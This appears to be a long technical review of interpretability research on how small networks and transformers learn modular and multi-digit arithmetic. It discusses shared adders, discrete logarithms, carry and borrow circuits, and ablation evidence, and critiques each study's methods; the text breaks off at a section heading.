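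The powers of 3 modulo 7 repeat after six steps, not seven, so a network cannot simply feed logarithms into its ordinary adder. For 5 × 6, the logarithms add up to 8, which is 2 modulo 6, and 3² = 9 gives the right answer, 2. An adder that works modulo 7 would turn 8 into 1 and return 3. The network could still share an adder that works on angles, since the identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y) hold for any x and y. It would place ordinary numbers about 51.4 degrees apart and logarithms 60 degrees apart. Only the recoding at the start and the reading of the answer at the end would differ between the two operations.

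*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives explicit weights for this design, in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their totals instead of applying ReLU. Each unit has a frequency k and two random shifts, or phases, ψ₁ and ψ₂. Apart from a constant factor, its weights for addition are

from a: cos(2πka/p + ψ₁)

from b: cos(2πkb/p + ψ₂)

to answer c: cos(2πkc/p + ψ₁ + ψ₂)

Call the three angles x, y and z, leaving out the phases. Squaring the unit's total produces several terms, including

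2cos(x + ψ₁)cos(y + ψ₂) = cos(x + y + ψ₁ + ψ₂) + cos(x − y + ψ₁ − ψ₂)

The output weight then multiplies this by cos(z + ψ₁ + ψ₂). In one term of the product the phases cancel, leaving ½cos(x + y − z), which is the score from the clock scheme and is highest when c = a + b. Every other term still contains a random phase, so these terms average to almost zero over many units.

Subtraction uses −b in place of b. Multiplication uses log a, log b and log c in place of a, b and c, and p − 1 in place of p. No power of a generator equals zero, so zero needs its own hidden unit. That unit is active only when a or b is zero, and it raises the score of the answer 0.

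Networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 develop similar weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* scores each hidden unit by how close its weights are to a wave of a single frequency. In a network with 500 hidden units, this score rose during training when the numbers were in logarithmic order. The score also rose in a network that learned sums of four numbers modulo 11, with the numbers in ordinary order. These results show that separate networks can use the same algorithm for the two operations, but not that one network would use the same units for both.

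The paper also conjectures that ordinary training succeeds on any formula of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), which means recoding each number, adding once and recoding the result. Addition, subtraction and multiplication all have this form. For other polynomials, the paper chains hand-made networks, one for each product and one to add the results. With enough hidden units, the chain can compute polynomials that standard networks fail to learn. A network could therefore have the components to compute such a formula even though training rarely combines them.

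### What the frequencies look like

A transformer gives a number the same starting vector, or embedding, whichever operator accompanies it. A network that adds and multiplies in this way therefore has to encode both the number and its logarithm in that vector, and use the operator token to determine which one reaches the adder.

Furuta and colleagues looked for such codes in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, with 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 MLP units. They usually trained on 30 per cent of the table and averaged results over three runs. At first, each network learned a single operation.

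For each frequency from 1 to 48, they measured how strongly the embedding varied over the numbers 0 to 96 as a cosine, and how strongly as a sine. They summarised the 96 results in two figures:

Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) = the share of components more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind

Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) = the average over frequencies of (weaker of cosine and sine / stronger of the two)

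An embedding that used five frequencies, each with equal cosine and sine components, would have an FFD of 10/96, or about 0.10. An embedding made only of cosines would have an FCR of 0.

| Operation | Frequencies in the embedding | FFD in training | FCR in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a few | falls | stays high |
| Subtraction | a few, much as in addition | falls | stays high |
| Multiplication | all of them, mostly as cosines | stays at 1 | falls |

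The falls happened at about the time test accuracy rose. For ab + b, which involves a product and a sum, both figures fell.

Discrete logarithms would produce the pattern for multiplication, even though it looks like the opposite of a clean code. Furuta and colleagues kept the numbers in ordinary order instead of ordering them by logarithm. Suppose a network stores a wave of a single frequency over the logarithms as a cosine and a sine. By a classical result on Gauss sums, this pair has exactly the same total strength at every frequency in ordinary order.

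Logarithms can also explain the excess of cosines. The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, half-way round the circle, so going from n to −n moves a wave of frequency k by k half-turns. If k is even, the wave has the same value at n and −n, and ordinary analysis finds only cosines, whereas for odd k it finds only sines. The network would therefore show a cosine bias if it relied mostly on even frequencies. The bias is only suggestive evidence of logarithms, because any code that treats n and −n alike would produce it. The network that learned a² + b² also had a cosine-heavy embedding, as expected, since a² and (−a)² are equal. Its output weights used a few frequencies, like the output weights for addition.

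*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) tested the ordering directly in two-layer transformers, also modulo 97. Xu found the directions in which training was changing the attention weights most, nudged the weights along each one, and recorded how much the network's internal activity changed for every pair of numbers. In a network trained on multiplication, the strongest frequency accounted for 5 per cent of the variation along the leading direction when the pairs were grouped by their product, and 32 per cent when they were grouped by the sum of their logarithms. An even spread across frequencies would give about 2 per cent. Logarithmic order weakened the pattern for addition, so reordering alone does not explain the improvement for multiplication.

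Subtraction fits the theory less well than its embedding suggests. Furuta and colleagues kept only the strongest frequencies in the network's scores. The loss stayed below 0.0000001 for addition but rose from about that level to 0.71 for subtraction, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about one half. Their subtraction network therefore did more than reuse the clean addition scheme with a sign flipped. Xu also reports a negative result for subtraction, finding no clear frequency pattern and leading directions that were no more concentrated than the lesser ones.

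One possible reason is that Furuta and colleagues gave the one-layer transformer no information about token positions, so it can distinguish a from b only because it produces its answer at the last token, which is b. The order of a and b matters for subtraction but not for addition or multiplication.

### Moving parts between networks

If addition and multiplication differ only in their coding, the body of a network trained on one (its attention and MLP layers) should work for the other once it has a new embedding and output layer. Furuta and colleagues came close to testing this. They froze either the embedding or the body of a trained network and trained the rest from scratch on another operation.

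Addition's embedding sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa. Multiplication's embedding hindered the learning of both, and their embeddings hindered the learning of multiplication, in some cases even with 90 per cent of the table used for training. But addition's body sped up the learning of multiplication, and vice versa. These results match the shared-adder argument's prediction that the coding is specific to an operation while the machinery in the middle is shared.

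Six related formulas support the same conclusion. Four are weighted sums, such as 2a + b, and two become products after shifting a by 1, since ab + b = (a + 1)b and ab − b = (a − 1)b. Networks trained from scratch needed 40 or 50 per cent of the table to learn them. With multiplication's frozen body, 30 per cent was enough for all six. With addition's body, 30 per cent was enough for all but ab − b, which needed 40. The embeddings helped with fewer formulas. With addition's embedding, networks learned the four weighted sums from 30 per cent of the table but failed on both products. With multiplication's embedding, they failed on the sums and needed 40 per cent for the products, down from 50.

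Failing this test does not show that two operations use different algorithms, because a frozen subtraction body failed on addition, multiplication and even subtraction, which it had already learned. Frozen addition and multiplication bodies also failed on a − b, and Furuta and colleagues suggest that subtraction may use a quite different algorithm. However, the same bodies learned 2a − b from only 30 per cent of the table, so they could subtract. Perhaps a − b is particularly hard to learn with a frozen body. The addition body also failed on (a + b)³, even though cubing the sum should need only a new output layer.

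Furuta and colleagues found that networks could learn all three operations with an embedding frozen at random values, so addition's embedding hinders learning because of what it contains. Perhaps keeping only a few frequencies removes distinctions that multiplication needs. The matching control for the bodies would be a body frozen at random weights. If a network with such a body could learn addition by training only new embeddings and outputs, the success of multiplication's body would be less impressive. Furuta and colleagues also used the same random seed for both stages of training, which may make transfer easier than between unrelated networks.

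Even when the same body can serve two operations in turn, one network might not use it for both together. Testing this requires training a single network on several operations.

### Three operations with one set of outputs

Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication, using the operator token to specify the operation. The network learned all three at about the same time, but it needed more than the 30 per cent of each table that had been enough for each operation alone. Accuracy on multiplication rose more slowly than on the other two.

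The network's weights combined patterns from the networks that had each learned one operation. Its embedding had the few strong frequencies of addition and the spread of cosines typical of multiplication, and its output side had the lopsided pattern of subtraction. Unlike in the separate networks, addition and subtraction produced the same frequency pattern in the scores, so the mixed network may well have found a common method for these two.

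Each operation needed more examples than before, although one might expect each to need fewer if all three had trained one adder. This doesn't rule out a shared adder, since the network also had to learn to switch between operations and had no extra units for doing so. But any sharing saved less data than the switching required.

Training on several formulas together did help with some harder ones. When the network trained only on a² + ab + b², it reached just 34 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent of the table, and it needed 80 per cent of the table to learn the formula. It did better when it also learned a² + b² and (a + b)². Half the sum of these two formulas is a² + ab + b², so the network could have reused what it computed for them, though it may have benefited only from a better embedding.

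The evidence from the mixed networks is all descriptive. Two codes in one embedding are equally consistent with one adder that receives whichever code the operator selects and with two adders that each use their own code. To distinguish these, one could remove the multiplication frequencies from the MLP layer and check whether the network still adds correctly, or patch the activity of the adding units from an addition problem into a multiplication problem.

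### Several answers from a shared trunk

In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to take a and b and compute both a + b and ab modulo 97 at once, each through its own output matrix. A three-operation version also computes a² + b². The operations share all the layers before the output matrices, with roughly 300,000 weights in total. Xu trained on half of all pairs, with six strengths of weight decay and three random seeds.

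This design makes the operations less likely to share an adder, because the trunk has to prepare every operation's answer in the same pass, whereas Furuta and colleagues' operator token allows the same units to serve different operations in different passes. Some separation in Xu's networks is therefore expected, and reuse would be more surprising.

Networks took much longer to learn operations together. At the strongest weight decay, Xu's single-operation networks learned addition or multiplication in about 2,500 to 3,100 steps, while the networks with two operations took between 9,700 and 16,100. Without weight decay, no network with two or three operations generalised.

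Xu reports that multiplication comes first, then a² + b², then addition, and suggests that the order reflects how the operations are related. The figures for two operations weakly support this.

| Weight decay | Addition, steps | Multiplication, steps | Lead of multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 ± 2,620 | 13,133 ± 2,748 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 ± 685 | 16,200 ± 712 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 ± 1,586 | 28,267 ± 1,190 | 200 |
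| 0.2 | 45,167 ± 1,307 | 45,067 ± 1,184 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 ± 3,172 | 98,833 ± 2,001 | −866 |

Every gap is much smaller than the spread across seeds. A small lead would still count if it recurred in every run, because both operations are in the same network. Xu reports such a lead, with a single exception in which addition led by 100 steps. If so, the bottom row must be wrong, because three runs in which addition led only once, by 100 steps, cannot average a lead of 866 steps for addition.

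With three operations the leads are larger. At the strongest weight decay, multiplication was ahead of addition by 12,600, 3,300 and 1,600 steps. Over all 15 runs, it came before addition in 12, tied in two and came later in one. The full order of multiplication, a² + b² and addition appears in only six of the 15. So multiplication tends to be learned before addition in this three-operation set, but the position of a² + b² is not consistent. The order is weak evidence about sharing, because two operations that use one adder could become accurate at different times if one developed its recoding more slowly.

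### Cosines that are near zero anyway

To see whether the operations compete, Xu compared their gradients, the lists of changes to the weights that would reduce each operation's error. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed. At the strongest weight decay, gradients for addition and multiplication had cosines of 0.24 to 0.38. Gradients for two batches of questions on the same operation had cosines of 0.77 to 0.84.

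In a model with hundreds of thousands of weights, unrelated gradients would have a cosine very close to zero. The gradients for the two operations were therefore substantially similar, though less so than gradients for the same operation. At a weight decay of 0.5, the cosines between operations ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, so the similarity depended on the training settings.

Xu also compared the output matrices. In the networks with two operations, the cosine between the matrices for addition and multiplication stayed between −0.08 and 0.08. With three operations, the cosine for every pair of matrices stayed between −0.01 and 0.008. Xu concludes that the network learns to read different operations from separate directions in the trunk.

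These cosines don't support that conclusion. Each output matrix has 97 × 128 = 12,416 entries, and the cosine between two random matrices of that size is typically about 1/√12,416, or 0.009. The matrices start out random and independent, so their cosines would be near zero before training. The values for three operations are about what chance would give. A value of 0.08 is nine times the typical random value, which would indicate a slight relation between the two matrices rather than unusual separation.

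Two matrices can also read the same directions when the cosine between them is zero. Suppose the trunk supplies two numbers, and each operation has four possible answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output's weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Second output's weights | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The cosine between these matrices is exactly zero, even though both read the same two numbers and differ only in how they label the answers. A shared adder would produce the same relation, because the multiplication output would be the addition output with the answers reordered. Testing whether two outputs read different parts of the trunk therefore requires comparing the sets of directions they read, ignoring the labels.

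Xu describes the results in two ways. One section describes the operations as overlapping directions in the weights "rather than disjoint modules". Another says that the trunk keeps them apart by "geometric separation rather than superposition". The gradients somewhat support the first description over the second, and the output matrices don't support one over the other.

### Solutions that resist compression

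Xu also tried to compress the trained networks by keeping only part of the change in each weight matrix from its initial to its final values. Keeping the strongest 64 of each change's 128 components left accuracy at about 1 per cent, which is chance. Keeping only the larger half of the individual changes had the same effect, as did scaling all the changes up or down by 5 per cent. Xu infers that the network spreads the operations over all its weights in a delicately balanced form.

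Weight decay complicates this test, which would otherwise be evidence against a compact addition circuit. At the strongest setting, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step, so after 13,000 steps only about two millionths of an initial value remains. The change in a matrix is therefore the trained matrix minus a random initial matrix that training has almost entirely erased. Discarding half of the components of this change puts part of that random matrix back into the network, where it acts as noise.

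Further figures fit this explanation. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, repeated the tests on three sizes of network, each with addition, multiplication and a² + b². In the two smaller sizes, 50 to 52 per cent of the components were needed to capture 90 per cent of the squared size of the weight changes. Across all three sizes, 77 to 80 per cent were needed to capture 99 per cent. For a square matrix of independent random numbers, the corresponding figures are about 51 and 77 per cent. The changes may be hard to compress mainly because they resemble random numbers, which are themselves hard to compress. Compressing the final weights instead would avoid the problem.

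Even a sound result would not show whether the operations use separate sub-circuits, because these tests damage all the operations together. A network with two entirely separate adders could be just as fragile as one with a single shared adder.

### The one ablation aimed at a single operation

None of the tests so far removed something from a network with several operations to see which of them suffered. Xu did this in 15 conditions, combining the three network sizes with five strengths of weight decay. For each operation, Xu found the ten weight directions that its gradients used most, removed those directions from the trained weights, and measured the drop in accuracy on every operation. A direction here is a fixed pattern of changes across many weights. Xu summarised the results as

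selectivity = (drop on the target − average drop on the others) / (drop on the target + average drop on the others)

Selectivity was above 0.96 in every condition. Removing the ten directions for addition reduced accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and left the other two operations within one point of their original accuracy. Removing the directions for both addition and multiplication also left accuracy on a² + b² almost unchanged.

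The separate outputs could account for much of this apparent triple dissociation, as they did for Shi and colleagues' masks, because addition's gradients include changes to addition's own output matrix. Inside the trunk, Xu reports a selectivity of 0.65 to 0.88. At 0.65, the other operations lose about a fifth as much accuracy as the target, and at 0.88 about a sixteenth. This selectivity is much weaker than 0.96, but it is still the best evidence of specialisation in these networks, because nothing in the design assigns parts of the trunk to operations.

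This is evidence of partial specialisation at most. Addition lost no more than 35 points when its ten directions were removed, so most of the adder survived, and the surviving part may be shared with the other operations. Repeating the test on two random halves of the addition table would again be a useful comparison. In Xu's two-operation networks with the weakest weight decay, gradients from two batches of questions on the same operation had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.49. Ten directions chosen for each half might therefore also do more damage to their own half, even though both halves are addition.

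Xu also measured how much the gradient directions of different operations overlap within the trunk, and got averages of 0.06 to 0.12, where 1 would mean complete overlap. These values don't show that training separated the operations. Whether they indicate sharing depends on the space that contains the directions. In a space of 128 dimensions, two random sets of ten directions overlap by 10/128 on average, or about 0.08, which is close to the values for the smallest network. In the much larger space of a layer's weights, random sets would hardly overlap at all, so a value of 0.06 would suggest sharing.

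Another of Xu's tests suggests that the three operations share parts of the network. During training, the weights moved mostly along a few directions, and removing any one of the first three directions harmed all three operations. However, the first direction accounts for at least 90 per cent of the movement, and removing that much would probably ruin any network, whether or not its operations shared parts. The test therefore needs a comparison with random damage of the same size.

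### Signs that a² + b² borrows from addition

A network that learns all three operations could reuse the sum and the product to compute a² + b², because a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab. To look for this reuse, Xu compared a network that learned only a² + b² with a three-operation network. Xu had earlier nudged the weights of networks trained on addition and found a strong pattern at frequencies 25 and 26. In the network that learned only a² + b², the strongest additive frequency was 17, and frequency 26 accounted for 9 per cent of the variation. In the three-operation network, frequency 26 was the strongest and accounted for 20 per cent.

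Xu takes this as direct evidence that a² + b² reuses the mechanism for addition. But Xu recorded the response in the trunk, before the separate outputs, and the shared network's trunk has to contain addition's frequencies whether or not a² + b² uses them. Finding frequency 26 there may show only that the network can add. The case for reuse would be much stronger if removing that frequency from the trunk lowered accuracy on a² + b² as well as on a + b.

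The algebra also explains only part of what the network does. Xu tried to predict how networks trained on a² + b² respond to a nudge, using waves over the sum and waves over the logarithms. These explained at most 4 per cent of the variation. Including products of the two kinds of wave raised this to 16 per cent, which is consistent with some combination of adding and multiplying.

### Separate directions and separate units

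Xu's ablation removed patterns of weights rather than units, so it does not show whether a transformer has some units for addition and others for multiplication. The transformers may resemble the hand-built network C, in which the sum and the difference had separate directions even though both units carried both answers. Xu found that the leading directions of change in the attention weights were spread almost evenly over all eight attention heads, with a largest share of about 0.14, compared with 0.125 for an even spread. Switching off single heads would probably miss whatever those directions do.

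Xu describes the operations as separable in the network's activations, but the ablation changed its weights. A weight direction can matter only for sums even when sums and products use the same activations. For instance, the direction might affect how the network converts a number to its place on the addition circle, but not the shared adder that follows. Removing that direction would then look like damage to a separate adder.

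The MLP layers are a better place to look for separate units. In the network of He and colleagues, which only adds, each hidden unit responds to a single frequency. If the same is true of a network that also multiplies, each MLP unit should follow a wave over a + b, a wave over log a + log b, or both. Sorting the units this way and removing each group in turn would test for a double dissociation. Furuta and colleagues' mixed network is well suited to this test because its operations share their outputs, so a clean separation could not result from giving each operation its own outputs.

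## Addition and subtraction of long numbers in small transformers

In modular arithmetic, a network can read each number as a single token, but transformers usually read long numbers one digit at a time and so have to carry and borrow between columns. Carrying and borrowing are similar enough that one circuit could do both. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both. In the networks that learned both, many attention heads are used for both operations. There is stronger evidence that addition and subtraction share the heads that fetch the digits than that they share the computation done on those digits.

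### Carrying from left to right

People usually add from the right, so each carry is ready when they need it. These transformers write their answers from the left, starting with the sign, so the first digit may depend on every column. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, the leading 1 comes from the units column, where 5 + 5 starts a carry that runs through all the others. If the last digit of the question were 4, the answer would be 099999, which differs in every position. (The networks always write the extra leading digit, even when it is zero.)

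Quirke and colleagues divide addition into small steps. For a column with digits d and d′, the first two are

base sum = (d + d′) mod 10

column carry = 0 if d + d′ is at most 8, 1 if it is at least 10, U if it is 9

U stands for uncertain, because a column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. The units column can't receive one, so a 9 there counts as 0. The algorithm replaces each U with the first 0 or 1 to its right. The table shows the steps for 3658 + 2345.

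| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 + 2 | 6 + 3 | 5 + 4 | 8 + 5 |
| Base sum | 5 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Column carry | 0 | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each answer digit is the base sum plus the resolved carry from the column on its right, modulo 10. The thousands column produces a carry of 0, so the leading digit is 0 and the full answer is 06003.

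A one-layer transformer has trouble with long cascades, in which a carry passes through two or more columns that each add up to 9. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez studied one that was about 99 per cent accurate but gave 0901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001. It carried from the units to the tens, but not from the tens to the hundreds. Long cascades occur in 1.35 per cent of random five-digit sums. The one-layer network among the 46 got 1.26 per cent of its test questions wrong, so these cascades could explain nearly all its errors.

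### Borrowing, and the sign of the answer

Subtraction follows the same plan. A column needs to borrow if d is smaller than d′ and doesn't if d is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only if the column on its right borrows from it. Here is 5443 − 2448:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 − 2 | 4 − 4 | 4 − 4 | 3 − 8 |
| Base difference, modulo 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
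| Column borrow | 0 | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved borrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

The resolved borrow in the top column also gives the sign. For 2448 − 5443 it is 1, so the answer is negative. Computing d − d′ in each column would then give the digits 7005 instead of 2995, so the algorithm switches to d′ − d in every column. A network that both adds and subtracts therefore has to distinguish sums, differences with a positive answer and differences with a negative answer. It can get the operator from the question and the sign from the first token of its answer.

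In principle, a single adder could do all of this if, for subtraction, the network first replaced each digit of the second number with 9 minus that digit. Equal digits then add up to 9, so the uncertain case in subtraction becomes the uncertain case in addition, and a carry means that the column does not need to borrow. The network would also add 1 to the total and drop the leading 1. For example, 5443 − 2448 becomes 5443 + 7551 + 1 = 12995, which gives 2995.

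### Forty-six networks

Most of the transformers had two or three layers with three or four heads each, and about 10 million weights. They handled numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Quirke and colleagues generated new questions at every training step and included extra cascades, which are rare in random sums. There are 10 billion possible five-digit additions, so these networks, unlike those of Csordás and colleagues, could not have stored the answers.

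Quirke and colleagues counted a network as accurate if it got fewer than 10 questions wrong in a million, which for mixed networks means fewer than 10 on each operation.

| Training | Networks | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 |
| Both, from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Both, starting from a trained adder | 14 | 10 |

They then searched each network for nodes that perform each step. A node is one attention head, or one MLP layer, at one position in the sequence. To count as the node for the carry in the tens column, for example, a head had to attend to the two tens digits at a position early enough for the result to be used. Its activity had to show the expected pattern, such as three clusters for 0, 1 and U, and removing it had to have the predicted effect. The nodes also had to be in the right order, since a network can't resolve a carry before it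 has computed the parts. One six-digit network had more than 30 such constraints.

All 27 accurate networks that could add passed. This is partly expected, because any network that adds correctly must combine the two digits of each column somewhere, and removing the node that does so will damage the answer. The order of the steps and the three clusters are less likely to arise by chance.

Because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, one attention head can account for many nodes. In a six-digit addition network, the same two heads fetch the digits for the base sum in nearly every column, moving one column to the right with each answer digit. The feedforward network of Csordás and colleagues failed to develop this kind of reuse.

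### Keeping only the mapped nodes

In a retention test, Quirke and colleagues kept the mapped nodes and fixed every other node at its average for that position. A five-digit addition network retained 0.94 of its normal accuracy with 48 of its 152 nodes kept, compared with 0.00 for random sets of the same size. The next table gives the results for two mixed networks.

| Mixed network | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
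|---|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| Eight digits | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

Comparing the map with random sets of nodes is a weak test. Even if only ten nodes in the five-digit network were indispensable, a random set of 48 would include all ten about five times in a million. A stricter test would keep most of the map and swap a few of its nodes for others.

Replacing the unmapped nodes' values with values from another sum, instead of with averages, left the five-digit network with only 0.62 of its accuracy. Values from another sum can introduce that sum's digits and carries, so the unmapped nodes probably influence the answer in the intact network, even though the mapped nodes can mostly compute the answer without them.

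The map was incomplete for subtraction. Quirke and colleagues traced this to heads in the last layer that deliver borrows, which the search had missed. Restoring a small group of these heads brought subtraction back. The heads matter much more for subtraction than for addition, which retained around 0.9 of its accuracy without them. This is some evidence of specialisation for subtraction, but not for addition. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

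### Following a carry to the answer

Quirke and colleagues studied how a carry travels through a run of nines, which finding nodes for each column doesn't show. They used four networks, two that only add and two that also subtract, with a six-digit and an eight-digit version of each. When they patched in activity from a question with a different deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed, and it stayed the same when the patch left the carry unchanged. When they moved the signal in small steps from "no carry" to "carry", the answer switched at a threshold instead of changing gradually.

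Several heads deliver the same carry, and no single one is necessary. The networks also depart from the algorithm, which settles every carry by the "=" sign. The trained networks compute each column's own carry immediately, as a yes or no, but they settle the cascade later, when producing the answer. The delay was two tokens in the five- and six-digit networks and three in the eight-digit ones. The patching experiments therefore support a simpler signal than the algorithm's 0, 1 and U, although the activity of some heads does fall into three clusters.

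### Putting a trained adder into a new network

Quirke and colleagues tested whether a network would build on an adder it already had by copying the weights of an accurate addition network into the first two layers and first three heads of a new one. They trained the new network on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition, leaving all the weights free to change.

One of the resulting networks used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the adder. The table shows how many nodes each kind of question needed, and the last column is the difference between the other two.

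| Kind of question | All 96 nodes | 48 inserted nodes | 48 new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

Of the nodes inserted from the old adder, 42 serve addition and 40 serve subtraction with a positive answer, so at least 34 must serve both. Training therefore adapted most of the old adder for both operations. Among the new nodes, the same reasoning guarantees only one that serves both. Another 35 nodes serve subtraction but not addition, and 29 of these make up more than half of the new nodes.

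Inserting a working adder makes sharing likely, because the network can reduce its errors by adjusting the adder. Networks trained from scratch are a fairer test, and Quirke and colleagues report that these also have nodes that serve both operations, so sharing doesn't depend on insertion. But the counts above come from a network with an inserted adder and may exaggerate how much a network shares when it learns both operations from scratch.

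Another way to look for sharing is to check whether a mixed network needs fewer nodes than a separate adder and subtractor combined. The next table gives the number of nodes in accurate networks, where the mixed ones were trained from scratch.

| Digits | Addition only | Subtraction only | Both of these together | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 45 to 52 | 58 | 103 to 110 | 80 |
| Eight | 57 | 91 | 148 | 168 |

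The six-digit network seems to use fewer nodes by sharing them between operations, but the eight-digit network doesn't. The mixed networks also had more layers and heads, which may have led them to spread the computation over more nodes, so the node counts are weak evidence about sharing.

Inserting an adder also did not reliably improve accuracy. At nine and ten digits, the networks that started with an adder made fewer subtraction errors (4 and 7 per million) than those trained from scratch (33 and 295). At eight and eleven digits, the networks that started with an adder made more (1,196 and 1,120 per million, compared with 7 and 13). There was only one network of each kind at each size, so chance could account for much of these differences.

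In two other networks, the experimenters restored the inserted weights to their original values every 100 steps. In one, they restored only the attention heads, and the network still learned to subtract, with 8 errors per million. In the other, they also restored the MLP layers, and the network made 3,120 errors per million. Subtraction could apparently use the adder's heads almost unchanged, but not its MLP layers. The two networks also had different numbers of heads, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The result is consistent with addition and subtraction fetching digits in the same way but processing them differently.

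### Which heads serve both operations

The published map of a six-digit mixed network shows what each head in its first layer does. At most positions where the network writes a digit, the same heads fetch the pair of digits for the base sum and for both kinds of difference. Another head handles carries and borrows. It does this for all three kinds of question in the two lowest columns, but some of the carries it handles in higher columns are used only for addition. The fourth head attends to the operator and the sign, so it is not tied to a particular column.

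Earlier in the sequence, addition and subtraction share some heads but not others. In the three lowest columns, one head distinguishes the certain cases from the uncertain ones for both operations. In two higher columns, one head does this for addition and a different head does it for subtraction, at the same position. Nothing in the task explains why these columns differ from the others. The network also uses a shortcut outside the algorithm. If the first digit of the question is an 8 or 9, the network shifts towards a positive answer, which is sometimes wrong.

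An attention head used for both addition and subtraction may do very little arithmetic. Once its attention weights are set, it can only pass on a weighted sum of what it reads. The MLP layer that follows can take the remainder modulo 10. Two heads that pass on the digits 7 and 5 are equally useful for 7 + 5 and 7 − 5. Quirke and colleagues treat the whole MLP layer at each position as one node, so we cannot tell from their map whether some of its units add while others subtract.

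In the six-digit mixed network, sums and differences go through the same final step in the last layer, which combines a digit with its carry or borrow. Tests showed that the choice between adding and subtracting is spread over many directions in the network's activity rather than controlled by a single one, so a search for one "operator unit" in this network would probably fail.

The project has released its networks, so anyone can extend this work. The *QuantaMaths* page for a six-digit mixed network has the trained weights and a list of which node performs each step. One could remove the MLP units that matter most for addition, leave the attention heads intact, and test whether the network can still subtract.

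### One algorithm, many layouts

Networks that follow the same algorithm can implement it differently. Four accurate six-digit addition networks, which differed in random seed or training length, all use 17 MLP nodes but between 28 and 35 attention nodes. One of them classifies the tens column twice when once would be enough, works through the columns in no obvious order, and computes simple carries that the algorithm makes unnecessary.

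Some of this surplus can disappear with more training. A five-digit network used 30 attention nodes after 15,000 training steps, while another with the same seed used 22 after 40,000. Neither made an error in a million questions. The number of nodes a network uses for addition therefore depends partly on how long it was trained.

The similarities between the networks seem more robust. In the earlier one-layer work, a second network with a different seed and optimiser and a slightly different answer format used the same steps as the first and failed on the same cascades. But these similarities hold among networks that take numbers as input in much the same way. The post *2 digit subtraction* describes a one-layer transformer that subtracts by a quite different method. Its activity rises and falls in waves as each number increases, and it combines the waves until only the size of the difference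 remains. This is closer to the clock scheme than to borrowing, so searching for borrow nodes would be the wrong way to find that network's subtraction circuit.

### Heads for the steps of a multiplication

Attention heads can also specialise in different steps of one operation. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition, multiplication and division. In the addition network, different heads attend to the current column and to the column that supplies the carry. The head ablations were done on a different network, which multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit and writes the answer backwards, so that the answer to 57257 × 2, 114514, is written as 415411. Writing backwards helps because the network can use the digits it has already written to work out the next carry.

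Qiu and colleagues replaced the output of each of the network's three attention heads with its average and measured the loss on three groups of examples: those that need only the product of two digits, those that need a carry, and those where one carry causes another. A loss of 0 means complete confidence in the right digit, and guessing among ten digits gives 2.3.

| Head removed | Product only | Carry | Further carry |
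|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each head is by far the most important for one group. Qiu and colleagues conclude that each head has a distinct, well-defined function and call the other effects minor, but those effects are not so minor. The network was almost perfect before, whereas a loss of 0.315 corresponds to a typical probability of 73 per cent for the right digit, and a loss of 1.258 to 28 per cent.

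The labels also don't quite match the effects of removing head 2. Qiu and colleagues identify this head as supplying the product of two digits, but a digit that needs a carry needs that product too, so removing the head should have been just as harmful in the other two groups. Perhaps the other heads also provide some information about the product, and the network relies on them more when a carry is involved.

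Qiu and colleagues chose three heads because the attention patterns then showed the clearest separation. With fewer heads, several steps shared one head. A network with a single head still got 84 per cent of these products right, and 89 per cent of sums in the addition task. With more than three heads, several heads did the same step. Heads and steps therefore matched one to one partly because the network had as many heads as there were steps.

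Addition and multiplication both need carries, so a network that learned both could use the same carry head for each. Qiu and colleagues studied the operations in separate networks, where this sharing could not occur.

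## One adder used for both numbers and variables

Csordás and colleagues found that a network that had to compute two sums with separate inputs and outputs learned addition twice, once for each sum. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) describes a small transformer that seems to need only one adder for both questions with numbers and questions with variables. When a question contains a variable, the transformer looks up its value and then adds, so it also composes two operations.

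### From b = 17 to the answer

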